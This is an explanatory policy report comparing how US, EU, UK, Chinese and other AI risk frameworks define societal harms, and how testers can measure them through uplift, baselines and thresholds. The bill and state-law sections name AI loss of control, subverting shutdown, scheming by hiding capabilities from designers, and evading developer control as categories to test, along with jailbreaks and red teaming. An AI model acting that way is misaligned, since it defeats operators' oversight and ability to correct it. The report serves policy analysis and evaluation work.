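# Societal harms in national AI risk frameworks, and how to evaluate AI models for them

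## What a national AI risk framework asks an evaluator to find out

A national AI risk framework is a law, bill, order, standard or official guideline in which a government sets out which harms from artificial intelligence (AI) must be managed, and how. Frameworks usually sort the harms into categories. Common ones are attacks by hostile states or terrorists who use AI, breakdowns of power grids and hospitals, job losses, damage to civil liberties, markets with too little competition, and manipulation of the public. Testing institutes, regulators, contractors and AI companies then evaluate whether a given AI model (the trained software at the core of a product such as a chatbot) causes one of these harms or makes it more likely. What they have to measure depends heavily on how the framework words the harm.

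### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

On 29 September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced a bill in the U.S. Congress under the number S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would give the Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, 90 days from enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The programme's first task would be to run standardised, classified tests and collect data on how likely "adverse AI incidents" are for each advanced AI system. An incident is adverse if it involves any of the following:

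- (A) loss of control, for instance a system that breaks its operators' rules or subverts a shutdown;
- (B) a risk that a foreign adversary, a terrorist organisation or another adversary of the US government weaponises the system;
- (C) a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure;
- (D) in the bill's own words, "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets";
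- (E) deception of its designers or operators by the system, for instance by hiding what it can do, which the bill calls scheming;
- (F) an attempt at any of these.

The programme would cover only systems whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, whether integer or floating-point. Reaching that total would take 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second at full speed, just under four months. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only after Congress approved it through a joint resolution that became law. This threshold suits some of the listed harms better than others. Police face-matching software bears directly on civil liberties, but the programme would not test it because it needs only a tiny fraction of that computing power.

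Anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies a covered system for commercial use would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials that may include the code, the training data and the model weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A developer that did not comply could not deploy the system in interstate or foreign commerce. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million per day of violation.

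The ban depends on taking part, so the bill lets a developer that has handed over everything the Department asked for release a model that did badly in every test. "Deploy" means only giving access to anyone outside the developer's custody, including through open-source release, so a company could use a model internally for months without triggering the ban. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, welcomes the bill in a commentary but counts this as a missed opportunity, along with the lack of any disclosure before training begins (MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, 2025). The bill is less clear about training than MIRI's criticism implies. Its definition of a covered developer includes a person "taking steps to initiate a training run", so the duty to take part, though not the ban, could start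 at that point.

The bill requires tests that match or exceed the jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) that the Department anticipates in real use. The red teams, testers who play the part of attackers, must be about as skilled as sophisticated malicious actors. Independent assessors would take part where feasible. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary must send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight that draws on the test data, and update it every year until the programme ends after seven years. If setting up the programme takes the full 90 days, 270 days remain to design the tests, run them and write the recommendation. The bill provides no new money for this, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post. The post also argues that although the Department would get no formal authority to regulate, compulsory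 disclosure with a penalty attached is regulation in practice.

### What the definition puts together

The six clauses cover very different things, so an evaluator cannot approach them all in the same way. Loss of control and scheming concern the model's own conduct, which testers can observe in a controlled environment, and researchers have developed a separate body of methods for this. Clauses (B), (C) and (D) cover the harms that reach society through people and institutions.

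Weaponisation depends on the adversary as much as on the model. The same model might greatly help a small group with no training but not a state laboratory that already has the knowledge. A threat to infrastructure can start with an attacker or with an operator who trusted a faulty recommendation. Clause (D) describes the condition of a whole country, including things like its labour market that are not present in a test session.

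Clause (D) is especially hard to reconcile with the instruction to estimate likelihood "for a given advanced AI system". If insurers across a region cut their clerical staff after buying products built on four different models, it is hard to say how much of the job loss to attribute to each model, or whether the loss would have been smaller without one of them. The word "incident" also fits poorly because, unlike a cyberattack, which has a date and a victim, an erosion of competition may take ten years and become visible only in retrospect.

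The definition in S. 2938 also joins civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets with "and", so, read literally, an incident has to erode all three before it counts. A model that put a million people out of work but did not erode civil liberties would fall outside the definition. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this. The bill also defines none of the three terms and gives no measure for "significant". Its wording varies between sections too. The opening section refers to "economic competitiveness", which usually means how a country's firms fare against foreign ones, while the definition uses "economic competition", which usually means rivalry between firms in a market. The section on the report to Congress uses "economic competition (including in labor markets)". Read strictly, that phrase is about whether employers compete for workers, so it might not cover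 a wave of layoffs.

The bill's supporters stress different parts of it. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, describes a programme for tracking concerns about national security, civil liberties and labour protections. MIRI's commentary praises the focus on catastrophic risk and lists loss of control, weaponisation, infrastructure and scheming, but omits clause (D). One part of the bill's instructions for the report to Congress has a similar emphasis. Its examples of test outcomes are weaponisation potential, self-replication, scheming, autonomous decision-making and automated AI development, which are all things a model does or can do. A later paragraph requires "comprehensive evaluations" of the potential to threaten competition and undermine civil liberties. An official with 270 days could complete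 the first part from laboratory tests but have very little evidence for the second.

### Where the bill stands

Congress has not enacted S. 2938. In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They cited recent cases in which swarms of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) had hacked into public websites and systems, and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that ran past the November election. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even manage to introduce a bipartisan AI safety bill before the election.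 Blumenthal again urged colleagues to support S. 2938 at a hearing on 30 September (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). The day before, the White House had announced that AI executives had signed a commitment to certain safety values, which President Trump called "morally binding".

The election gave Democrats control of Congress from January 2027, and they plan to introduce bills that require independent testing of advanced AI, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (Claims Journal, 2026). Any such bill is unlikely to become law while Trump is in office, because he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If both chambers don't pass S. 2938 before the present Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce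 it again.

### The basic concepts

Evaluators need much the same vocabulary whichever framework they work under.

A *harm* is damage to people or to something they value, a *hazard* is anything that could cause harm, and *risk* combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Hawley supplied a usable example at the September hearing, where, as Roll Call reported, he spoke of AI agents that "crash a hospital ER". The harm is the patients who go untreated. The hazard is a model able to break into hospital computers, and the risk depends on how often such break-ins succeed and how many patients each one affects. A common way of putting a number on risk is the expected harm:

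expected harm = Σ (probability of an outcome × severity of that outcome)

A hypothetical outage that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would injure 500 patients has an expected harm of 0.5 injuries a year. So does an outage that has a 1-in-10 chance each year and would injure five. Few health ministers would treat these as the same problem, which is a good reason to report probability and severity separately, alongside expected harm.

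S. 2938 does not distinguish between these terms. Clause (B) counts a "risk" of weaponisation as an incident, and clause (C) counts a "threat" to infrastructure, so a hazard is enough under either clause. Clause (D) requires an erosion, which is a harm. The programme would therefore estimate the likelihood of a hazard under (B) and (C) but of a harm under (D), and adding these estimates together would be meaningless. An earlier Senate bill, the *PREPARED for AI Act*, instead defined an "adverse incident" by what an AI malfunction directly or indirectly leads to.

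An *evaluation* is any systematic way of gathering evidence on whether an AI model or system causes or enables a harm. A *capability test* is an evaluation that measures what a model can do under test conditions, regardless of what happens in actual use. For example, asking a model to find a planted flaw in a copy of a hospital's booking software is a capability test. Counting real outages in hospitals that use the model is an evaluation but not a capability test. If the model finds the flaw, the testers know that it can, but not whether anyone will ask it to. If it fails, they can't conclude that it lacks the ability, because a more skilled tester might have got it to succeed, which is why the bill requires expert red teams.

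Evaluators can measure at three levels. At the *model level* they examine the model alone, at the *system level* the product together with its users, and at the *society level* a population or an economy. For a model that ranks job applications, testers can check whether changing only the name on a CV changes its score (model), whether recruiters who see the rankings follow or overrule them (system), and whether some groups find work less often in the places where employers use the model (society). Evaluators can't assume that a result at one level holds at the next, because recruiters might correct for a biased model, or a product might show them only the top ten names from an even-handed one. S. 2938 does not separate the first two levels, since it defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool". All the materials it lists for developers to hand over describe the model or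 the product. The Secretary could ask for more, but an AI developer does not hold the national employment records needed to check the society-level effect in the hiring example.

The *baseline* is what would happen without the AI model, and *uplift* is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the baseline tools:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the baseline tools)

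Suppose 100 novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine and 10 succeed, while 25 of another 100 succeed with the model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. If 24 of the search-engine group had succeeded, the uplift would be only 1 point and the model group's result would be no cause for alarm, so testers can infer little about risk from a success rate alone. In an experiment like this, testers create the baseline by giving one group no access to the model. They cannot do this for a labour market, because there is no otherwise identical economy without AI to compare, so they have to estimate the baseline from earlier trends or from comparable regions and firms.

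When evaluators cannot measure a harm directly, they use an *indicator*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the harm. For example, the number of advertisements for junior clerical posts can stand in for the state of the labour market for clerks. That number can also fall because interest rates have risen, so an indicator needs a baseline as much as a test does.

A *threshold* is a test result or level of risk, fixed in advance, that triggers a stated action. For example, a government might decide that a developer must delay release if uplift on the laboratory task exceeds 10 percentage points. S. 2938 contains no threshold in this sense. Its figure of 10^26 operations determines which models the programme covers before anyone has tested them. For societal harm, the closest it comes to a threshold is the word "significant" in clause (D), which the bill does not quantify.

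## Which harms different governments name

S. 2938 would cover weaponisation, infrastructure, civil liberties and jobs in a single testing programme. Most other frameworks separate these harms, because the frameworks differ in what they regulate. A *use-based* framework sets duties for particular uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants or matching faces for the police, however simple the software. A *model-based* framework sets duties for the most capable models, however customers use them, and usually identifies those models by the computing power used to train them.

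Governments tend to deal with discrimination through rules on uses, and with weapons and cyberattacks through rules on models, because each design suits some harms better than others. If biased software leads a bank to reject a loan applicant, a legislature can place duties on the bank that chose the software and on its supplier, and a regulator already supervises lending. The legislature has nobody comparable to regulate when someone uses a chatbot to help make a nerve agent, since that person will not submit to an audit. The last law-abiding party with any control is the developer, when it decides whether and how to release the model.

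Whether rules target uses or models largely determines what evidence an evaluator collects. Use-based rules call for system-level evidence, such as how recruiters and applicants fare with a particular hiring product. Model-based rules call for capability tests. Neither approach has an obvious place for job losses across an economy or a market with too few competitors, because these harms come from many uses of many models.

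### Federal guidance in the United States

The most detailed federal list of AI harms comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Following it is voluntary. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) applies to any sector and any use. It describes the qualities of a trustworthy system, such as safety, privacy and fairness, and arranges the work of managing risk under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The list itself is in a companion document on generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content), NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*. It has twelve entries:

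- easier access to information or design capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- confabulation, meaning false content that a model presents with confidence;
- dangerous, violent or hateful content;
- loss of data privacy;
- environmental impacts of the computing that models need;
- harmful bias, and homogenisation (outputs that are too alike);
- human-AI configuration, which covers over-reliance on a system and emotional entanglement with it;
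- information integrity, including large-scale disinformation campaigns;
- information security, including automated hacking;
- intellectual property;
- obscene, degrading or abusive content;
- value chain and component integration, meaning third-party parts or data that nobody can trace.

Labour markets are not on the list. The profile mentions them only as an example of an effect at the "ecosystem" level, beyond any single system or organisation, and adds in a footnote that few studies had looked at generative AI and jobs. NIST limited the profile to risks for which evidence already existed in 2024, so a missing entry may mean only that the research had not been done. In another footnote, NIST accepts that people may reasonably disagree about which baseline to use when measuring disparities between groups, so the profile concentrates on examples in which someone ends up worse off than with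 no AI system at all.

NIST is revising its 2023 framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. The instruction does not cover the 2024 profile, but at least three of the profile's twelve risks (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts) deal with those subjects. An agency that builds a contract around the twelve risks should write their definitions into the contract, in case NIST changes them. NIST also released a concept note in April 2026 for a new profile to guide operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

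NIST also houses the federal centre that tests commercial models. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name follows an executive order of September 2026 in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that only some agencies had done so. Developers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, but the centre applies it to models already on sale.

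CAISSI's remit is much narrower than the list of twelve. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). It also checks foreign models for backdoors and covert influence. The only competition it covers is between countries. CAISSI must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, so it has a stake in how foreign governments regulate, which matters to any government that relies on its test results.

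### The White House proposals

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, makes non-binding recommendations to Congress in seven areas: children, communities, intellectual property, free speech, innovation, the workforce and the relation between federal and state law. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes that earlier White House documents on AI laid out strategy, whereas this one explicitly calls on Congress to legislate (*A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*).

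It includes some familiar categories of harm, but with unfamiliar content. On civil liberties, it presents the government as the threat and says Congress should stop federal agencies from coercing AI companies into changing content for partisan reasons, and give citizens a way to seek redress. It does not mention discrimination by AI systems. The only harm it names from new data centres' energy use is a possible rise in household electricity bills, not pollution. On competition, it proposes grants and technical help for small businesses, and would let copyright holders bargain jointly with AI companies without antitrust liability. Its only recommendation on national security is that the responsible agencies have enough technical capacity to understand the most advanced models and plan for any problems.

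On jobs, the White House recommends training and more federal study of "trends in task-level workforce realignment driven by AI". It proposes no duty for any developer or employer. The study would measure AI's effects across society, which the model-based laws and bills in the United States do not call for.

The document also recommends that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Only the federal government could then regulate AI development, and states could not penalise a developer because someone else broke the law with its model. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and could still set rules for their own use of AI, including by the police.

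### Catastrophic risk in California, New York and Congress

California has the kind of law that this recommendation would displace. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, the day the senators introduced S. 2938, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The central term is "catastrophic risk". In the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

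- it gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and reduce these risks. It does not specify which tests to run or what results a model must achieve.

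New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 brought its wording close to California's. Illinois lawmakers have also passed a bill on frontier model safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of state laws with the draft federal Great American AI Act.

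Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released that draft in June 2026. It also dealt with workforce development, AI literacy and international standards. In July they and four colleagues introduced a separate bill on frontier models that grew out of the same effort (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The bill, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). Like S. 2938, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

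The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adopts most of California's definition, including the casualty and damage figures. Three features of that definition exclude most of the harms in clause (D) of S. 2938. The harm must be death, serious injury or loss of property, so lost wages and lost rights don't count. It must arise from a single incident, so a thousand separate accidents with one death each would not qualify. And the bill doesn't count a fall in the value of equity as loss of property, so a stock-market crash set off by AI trading agents would probably fall outside the definition even if investors lost trillions of dollars.

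The federal bill adds cyber weapons to California's weapons clause and replaces "expert-level" assistance with assistance "that is not publicly available". Testers could apply California's absolute standard by asking specialists to grade a model's answers, whereas the federal wording would require them to establish a baseline of what a determined person could already find. Both texts exclude information that is available in much the same form from a source other than a *foundation model* (a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks). A developer could therefore cite a textbook in its defence, but could not argue that its model is harmless because a rival's chatbot already provides the same information.

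The sponsors define an acceptable level of risk reduction by weighing costs and benefits. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. Suppose a model has a 1-in-100 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people, or 100 expected deaths, but is certain to save 200 lives through better drug research. On a plain reading of expected values, it passes. The bill contains no ceiling on catastrophic risk and no common unit for comparing deaths with, say, economic growth, so whoever judges the model would have to supply both.

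For the largest developers, those judges would be independent verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. Applicants for a licence would have to set out their benchmarks and methods and show that they are independent of the AI industry. They could lose the licence if technical progress made their methods obsolete. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to publish a risk framework and pay for a yearly audit of its compliance with that framework. A "very large" one, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also face assessment by a licensed verifier. Because a company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, a laboratory that has spent $10 billion on research but sold almost nothing would have neither set of duties. The Office of Rep. Lori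 Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) confirms that each higher tier carries the duties of the tiers below it.

Unlike the ban in S. 2938, the risk framework has to cover internal use. A large developer must describe how it decides whether to use a model itself, as well as whether to release it. The computing threshold is weaker because Commerce officials could raise it above 10^26 operations but not lower it. The bill tells them to take account of more efficient algorithms, but these let developers reach the same capability with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

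### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) uses both designs in one law, and unlike most of the American texts it is binding. Its use-based part has two tiers. Since February 2025 it has prohibited certain practices outright, including:

- manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm;
- exploitation of people's age, disability or poverty to the same end;
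- social scoring;
- predictions that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits;
- scraping of facial images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases;
- emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious cases.

The EU AI Act also lists high-risk uses, a tier below its prohibitions, in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Some users, mainly public bodies, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using them. The Digital Omnibus, a package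 of amendments to EU digital law, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys. For the next year, an EU evaluator who examines a hiring tool is therefore mostly preparing for future duties, although discrimination and data protection law already applies.

The AI Act's employment entry shows that a use-based list can include employment without covering job losses. The entry covers software that filters applications, allocates tasks, monitors staff or helps decide on promotion and dismissal. The Act protects the fair treatment of each worker, but the total number of jobs is outside its scope. Replacing half of a company's call-centre staff with a chatbot therefore does not trigger the entry, although using software to choose whom to dismiss does.

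The model-based part applies to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. Systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale to the products that others build on them. It also has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

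The definition could cover almost any large social harm, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025, narrows it considerably in practice. Developers who sign the code must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation, meaning the distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among powerful decision-makers. They must also consider whether other systemic risks arise, and the code's examples include risks to privacy, non-discrimination, the environment and economic security. For these, the developer decides whether the risk is systemic enough to analyse further. An early draft of the code included large-scale discrimination in the main list, alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

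Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. A developer that has not signed is still legally required to assess systemic risk, and must persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has no general AI statute comparable to the EU's. A 2023 government white paper left existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety and fairness, in their own fields, so discrimination by a hiring tool falls mainly under equality and data protection law. A separate government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests models. It was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025.

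When it changed its name, AISI said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. However, its 2025 research agenda still included work on how models influence people and on society's resilience to AI. A ministry can therefore look to AISI to find out whether a chatbot can shift voters' opinions, but has to commission work elsewhere on whether the chatbot treats ethnic groups equally. AISI has no statutory power to demand models from developers and has relied on their cooperation.

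### China

China has the broadest official list, version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, published it in September 2025 with China's computer emergency response centre. The framework sorts risks by source. Technical risks, such as faulty algorithms and poisoned data, come from AI itself. Application risks come from its use, and range from illegal content and cyberattacks to the loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, the environment and ethics.

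Employment has its own entry among the derivative risks. The concern is that AI raises the economic standing of capital, technology and data while lowering the value of labour, so that demand for traditional workers falls sharply. This is a shift in who benefits from production, whereas the White House document is about tasks and skills. An evaluator would look for this shift in labour's share of national income as well as in unemployment figures. Another entry covers data centres that use up electricity, land and water. The framework also proposes grading risks by the setting in which people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. This combines the use-based and model-based designs and adds scale, which neither design measures directly.

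TC260's framework is guidance. China's binding rules mostly regulate how AI is used, and most concern content. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) prohibit providers that serve the public in mainland China from generating content that endangers national security or undermines the political system. They also require providers to take steps to prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, sex, age and occupation, and prohibit them from using an advantage in algorithms, data or platforms to monopolize or compete unfairly. Rules in force since September 2025 require labels on AI-generated content. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, adds a general commitment to monitor and assess AI risks. No rule obliges companies to act on the framework's entry on employment.

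The Chinese rules on information and the European rules on manipulation protect different things, though they might look like the same harm category. The EU prohibits techniques that impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, whatever the message. The Chinese measures also forbid particular messages, and accurate political criticism could breach them. Test results under one set of rules would be weak evidence of compliance with the other.

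### South Korea, India and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also combines the two designs. It lists "high-impact" uses, including energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, health care, transport, hiring, loans and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations. It also places safety duties on developers of very large models. An implementing decree defines these models by the same 10^26 threshold as the American texts. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

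India chose guidance over a new law. The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which its IT ministry released in November 2025, name malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risk, loss of control and threats to national security. They use "systemic risk" in yet another sense, which includes disruption caused by market concentration. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 mentions criminal use, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement as dangers, but contains no penalties for companies.

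### The lists side by side

The table below compares the main frameworks. "Binding" means legislation that is in force, or enacted with a start date, requires developers or users of AI to act on the harm. "Named" means an official document lists the harm without imposing such a duty. Bills do not count, nor do general laws that also apply to AI, such as those on equality or antitrust.

| Harm category | US federal | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | European Union | United Kingdom (AISI) | China |
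|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security misuse | Named | Binding | Binding | Named | Named; binding for content |
| Critical infrastructure | Named; NIST profile in preparation | Binding only for catastrophic incidents | Binding from December 2027 | Named, through cyberattacks | Named |
| Labour | Named, as a subject for study | Absent | Binding from December 2027 for treatment of workers; job losses absent | Absent | Named, including job losses |
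| Civil liberties and discrimination | Named: bias and privacy by NIST, censorship by the White House | Absent | Binding: prohibitions now, high-risk uses from December 2027 | Bias outside its focus | Binding for discrimination |
| Competition between firms | Absent | Absent | Named at most indirectly, as economic security | Absent | Binding |
| Manipulation and information | Named by NIST; under revision | Absent | Binding | Named, as research on influence | Binding, mainly as control of content |
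| Environment | Named by NIST; under revision | Absent | Binding, but only to document a model's energy use | Absent | Named |

A "binding" entry does not give an evaluator a pass mark. The EU's rules on high-risk uses require a supplier to look for bias that could lead to discrimination, but set no maximum difference between groups. California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion define the size of the catastrophe, not the probability at which a developer has to act. Where an entry is "absent", other laws may still apply. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, so an employer there may face a duty on discrimination that the state's frontier law does not contain.

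The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest to a common international list of harms. Chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and written with the help of more than 100 experts, it reviews evidence and makes no rules. It lists criminal use of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons under misuse; reliability and loss of control under malfunctions; and labour markets and human autonomy under systemic risks. Human autonomy includes people's growing reliance on AI for thinking and companionship. The 2025 edition had six systemic risks: labour markets, unequal access to AI research between countries, market concentration, the environment, privacy, and copyright. Only labour markets still have their own section, although hardly any government has attached a legal duty to this risk.

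## How much attention each harm gets, and why

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) measures both how often and how fully US federal documents cover each harm, because a framework can name a harm in one sentence and never return to it. The study builds on work by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research programme that has classified more than 1,000 AI laws, standards and policies by the risks they cover.

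The study covers 684 documents, including bills, statutes, executive orders and agency guidance, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model scored each document on 24 risks. A document got 1 if it did not mention the risk, 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3 if it described clear measures in detail, typically over at least a paragraph. Two figures follow from these scores:

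breadth = documents that mention the risk ÷ all 684 documents

depth = documents that treat the risk in detail ÷ documents that mention it

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents that treat it in detail | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 | 22% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 | 26% |
| Fraud and scams | 160 | 23% | 62 | 39% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 130 | 19% | 50 | 38% |
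| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 | 16% | 48 | 43% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 | 43% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 | 5% |
| Inequality and job quality | 36 | 5% | 7 | 19% |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 3% | 1 | 5% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2% | 0 | 0% |

The top row covers flaws that let someone break into an AI system or manipulate it. The use of AI to attack other targets comes under cyberattacks and weapons, which a third as many documents mention but in about twice the depth. Federal documents don't neglect social harms in general, since discrimination gets almost the same depth as weapons. The harms they treat thinly are mostly economic and environmental. Seven documents from six years discuss inequality and job quality in detail, a category that includes the automation of jobs. No document discusses in detail the devaluation of human effort, which covers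 the effects on writers, musicians or programmers when AI can reproduce their work.

The 24 risks don't exactly match the categories in S. 2938. None is specifically about critical infrastructure. The closest to economic competition is power centralisation, meaning the concentration of power and resources among those who own powerful AI. "Competitive dynamics", which 251 documents mention, is a weaker match because it concerns developers or states that release unsafe systems because they are racing each other. Some of the percentages also rest on very few documents. Only one of the 21 documents on power centralisation goes into detail, so a second would double that risk's depth.

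### Comparing attention with expert opinion

Hung and colleagues also examined whether the most vulnerable parts of the economy get the most attention, using an expert survey from the same MIT programme. For that survey, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 specialists from 37 countries in three rounds in late 2025. In this Delphi study, participants saw each other's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds and could change their own. Participants rated how vulnerable 14 sectors were to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), taking into account how much a sector depends on AI and how badly the harm would hurt it. They rated only risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

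The comparison puts each rating on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracts the sector's share of the documents on that risk:

attention divergence = (rating − 1) ÷ 4 − (documents that mention both risk and sector ÷ documents that mention the risk)

The experts gave finance and insurance a median rating of 5 for vulnerability to fraud, which converts to (5 − 1) ÷ 4 = 1.0. Only 20% of the documents that mention fraud also mention finance, so the divergence is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

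Hung and colleagues give each sector one score by squaring its 24 divergences, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This gives large divergences extra weight. Divergences of 0.8 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.5, but this method gives 0.58. Squaring also removes minus signs, so a sector's score rises whether attention exceeds its vulnerability or falls short of it.

Finance has the largest divergence score. Experts rated it extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, but only 93 documents mention it, compared with 415 for national security. When Hung and colleagues also adjusted the scores for depth, finance and health care had the widest divergences.

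The divergence formula subtracts a share of documents from an opinion on a five-point scale. These have no common unit, so a divergence of 0.8 for finance does not mean that finance lacks 80% of the protection it needs. For a sector with a rating of 5, the divergence would reach zero only if every document on the risk mentioned that sector, but a law on fraudulent medical claims, for example, need not mention broadcasters. Most sectors have middling or high ratings, so most divergences are positive whatever Congress does. The scores can help in choosing which sectors to investigate first, but someone would then have to read the rules that already apply to those sectors.

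A score for a sector also can't show whether a harm such as inequality gets too little attention. The survey's severity ratings are more useful for that. If governments and companies take no further precautions, the experts expect power centralisation to be about as severe as cyberattacks and weapons (3.47 against 3.49 out of 5), yet more than five times as many federal documents mention cyberattacks and weapons as mention power centralisation. Even with cost-effective precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 11% for inequality and unemployment and 12% for cyberattacks and weapons.

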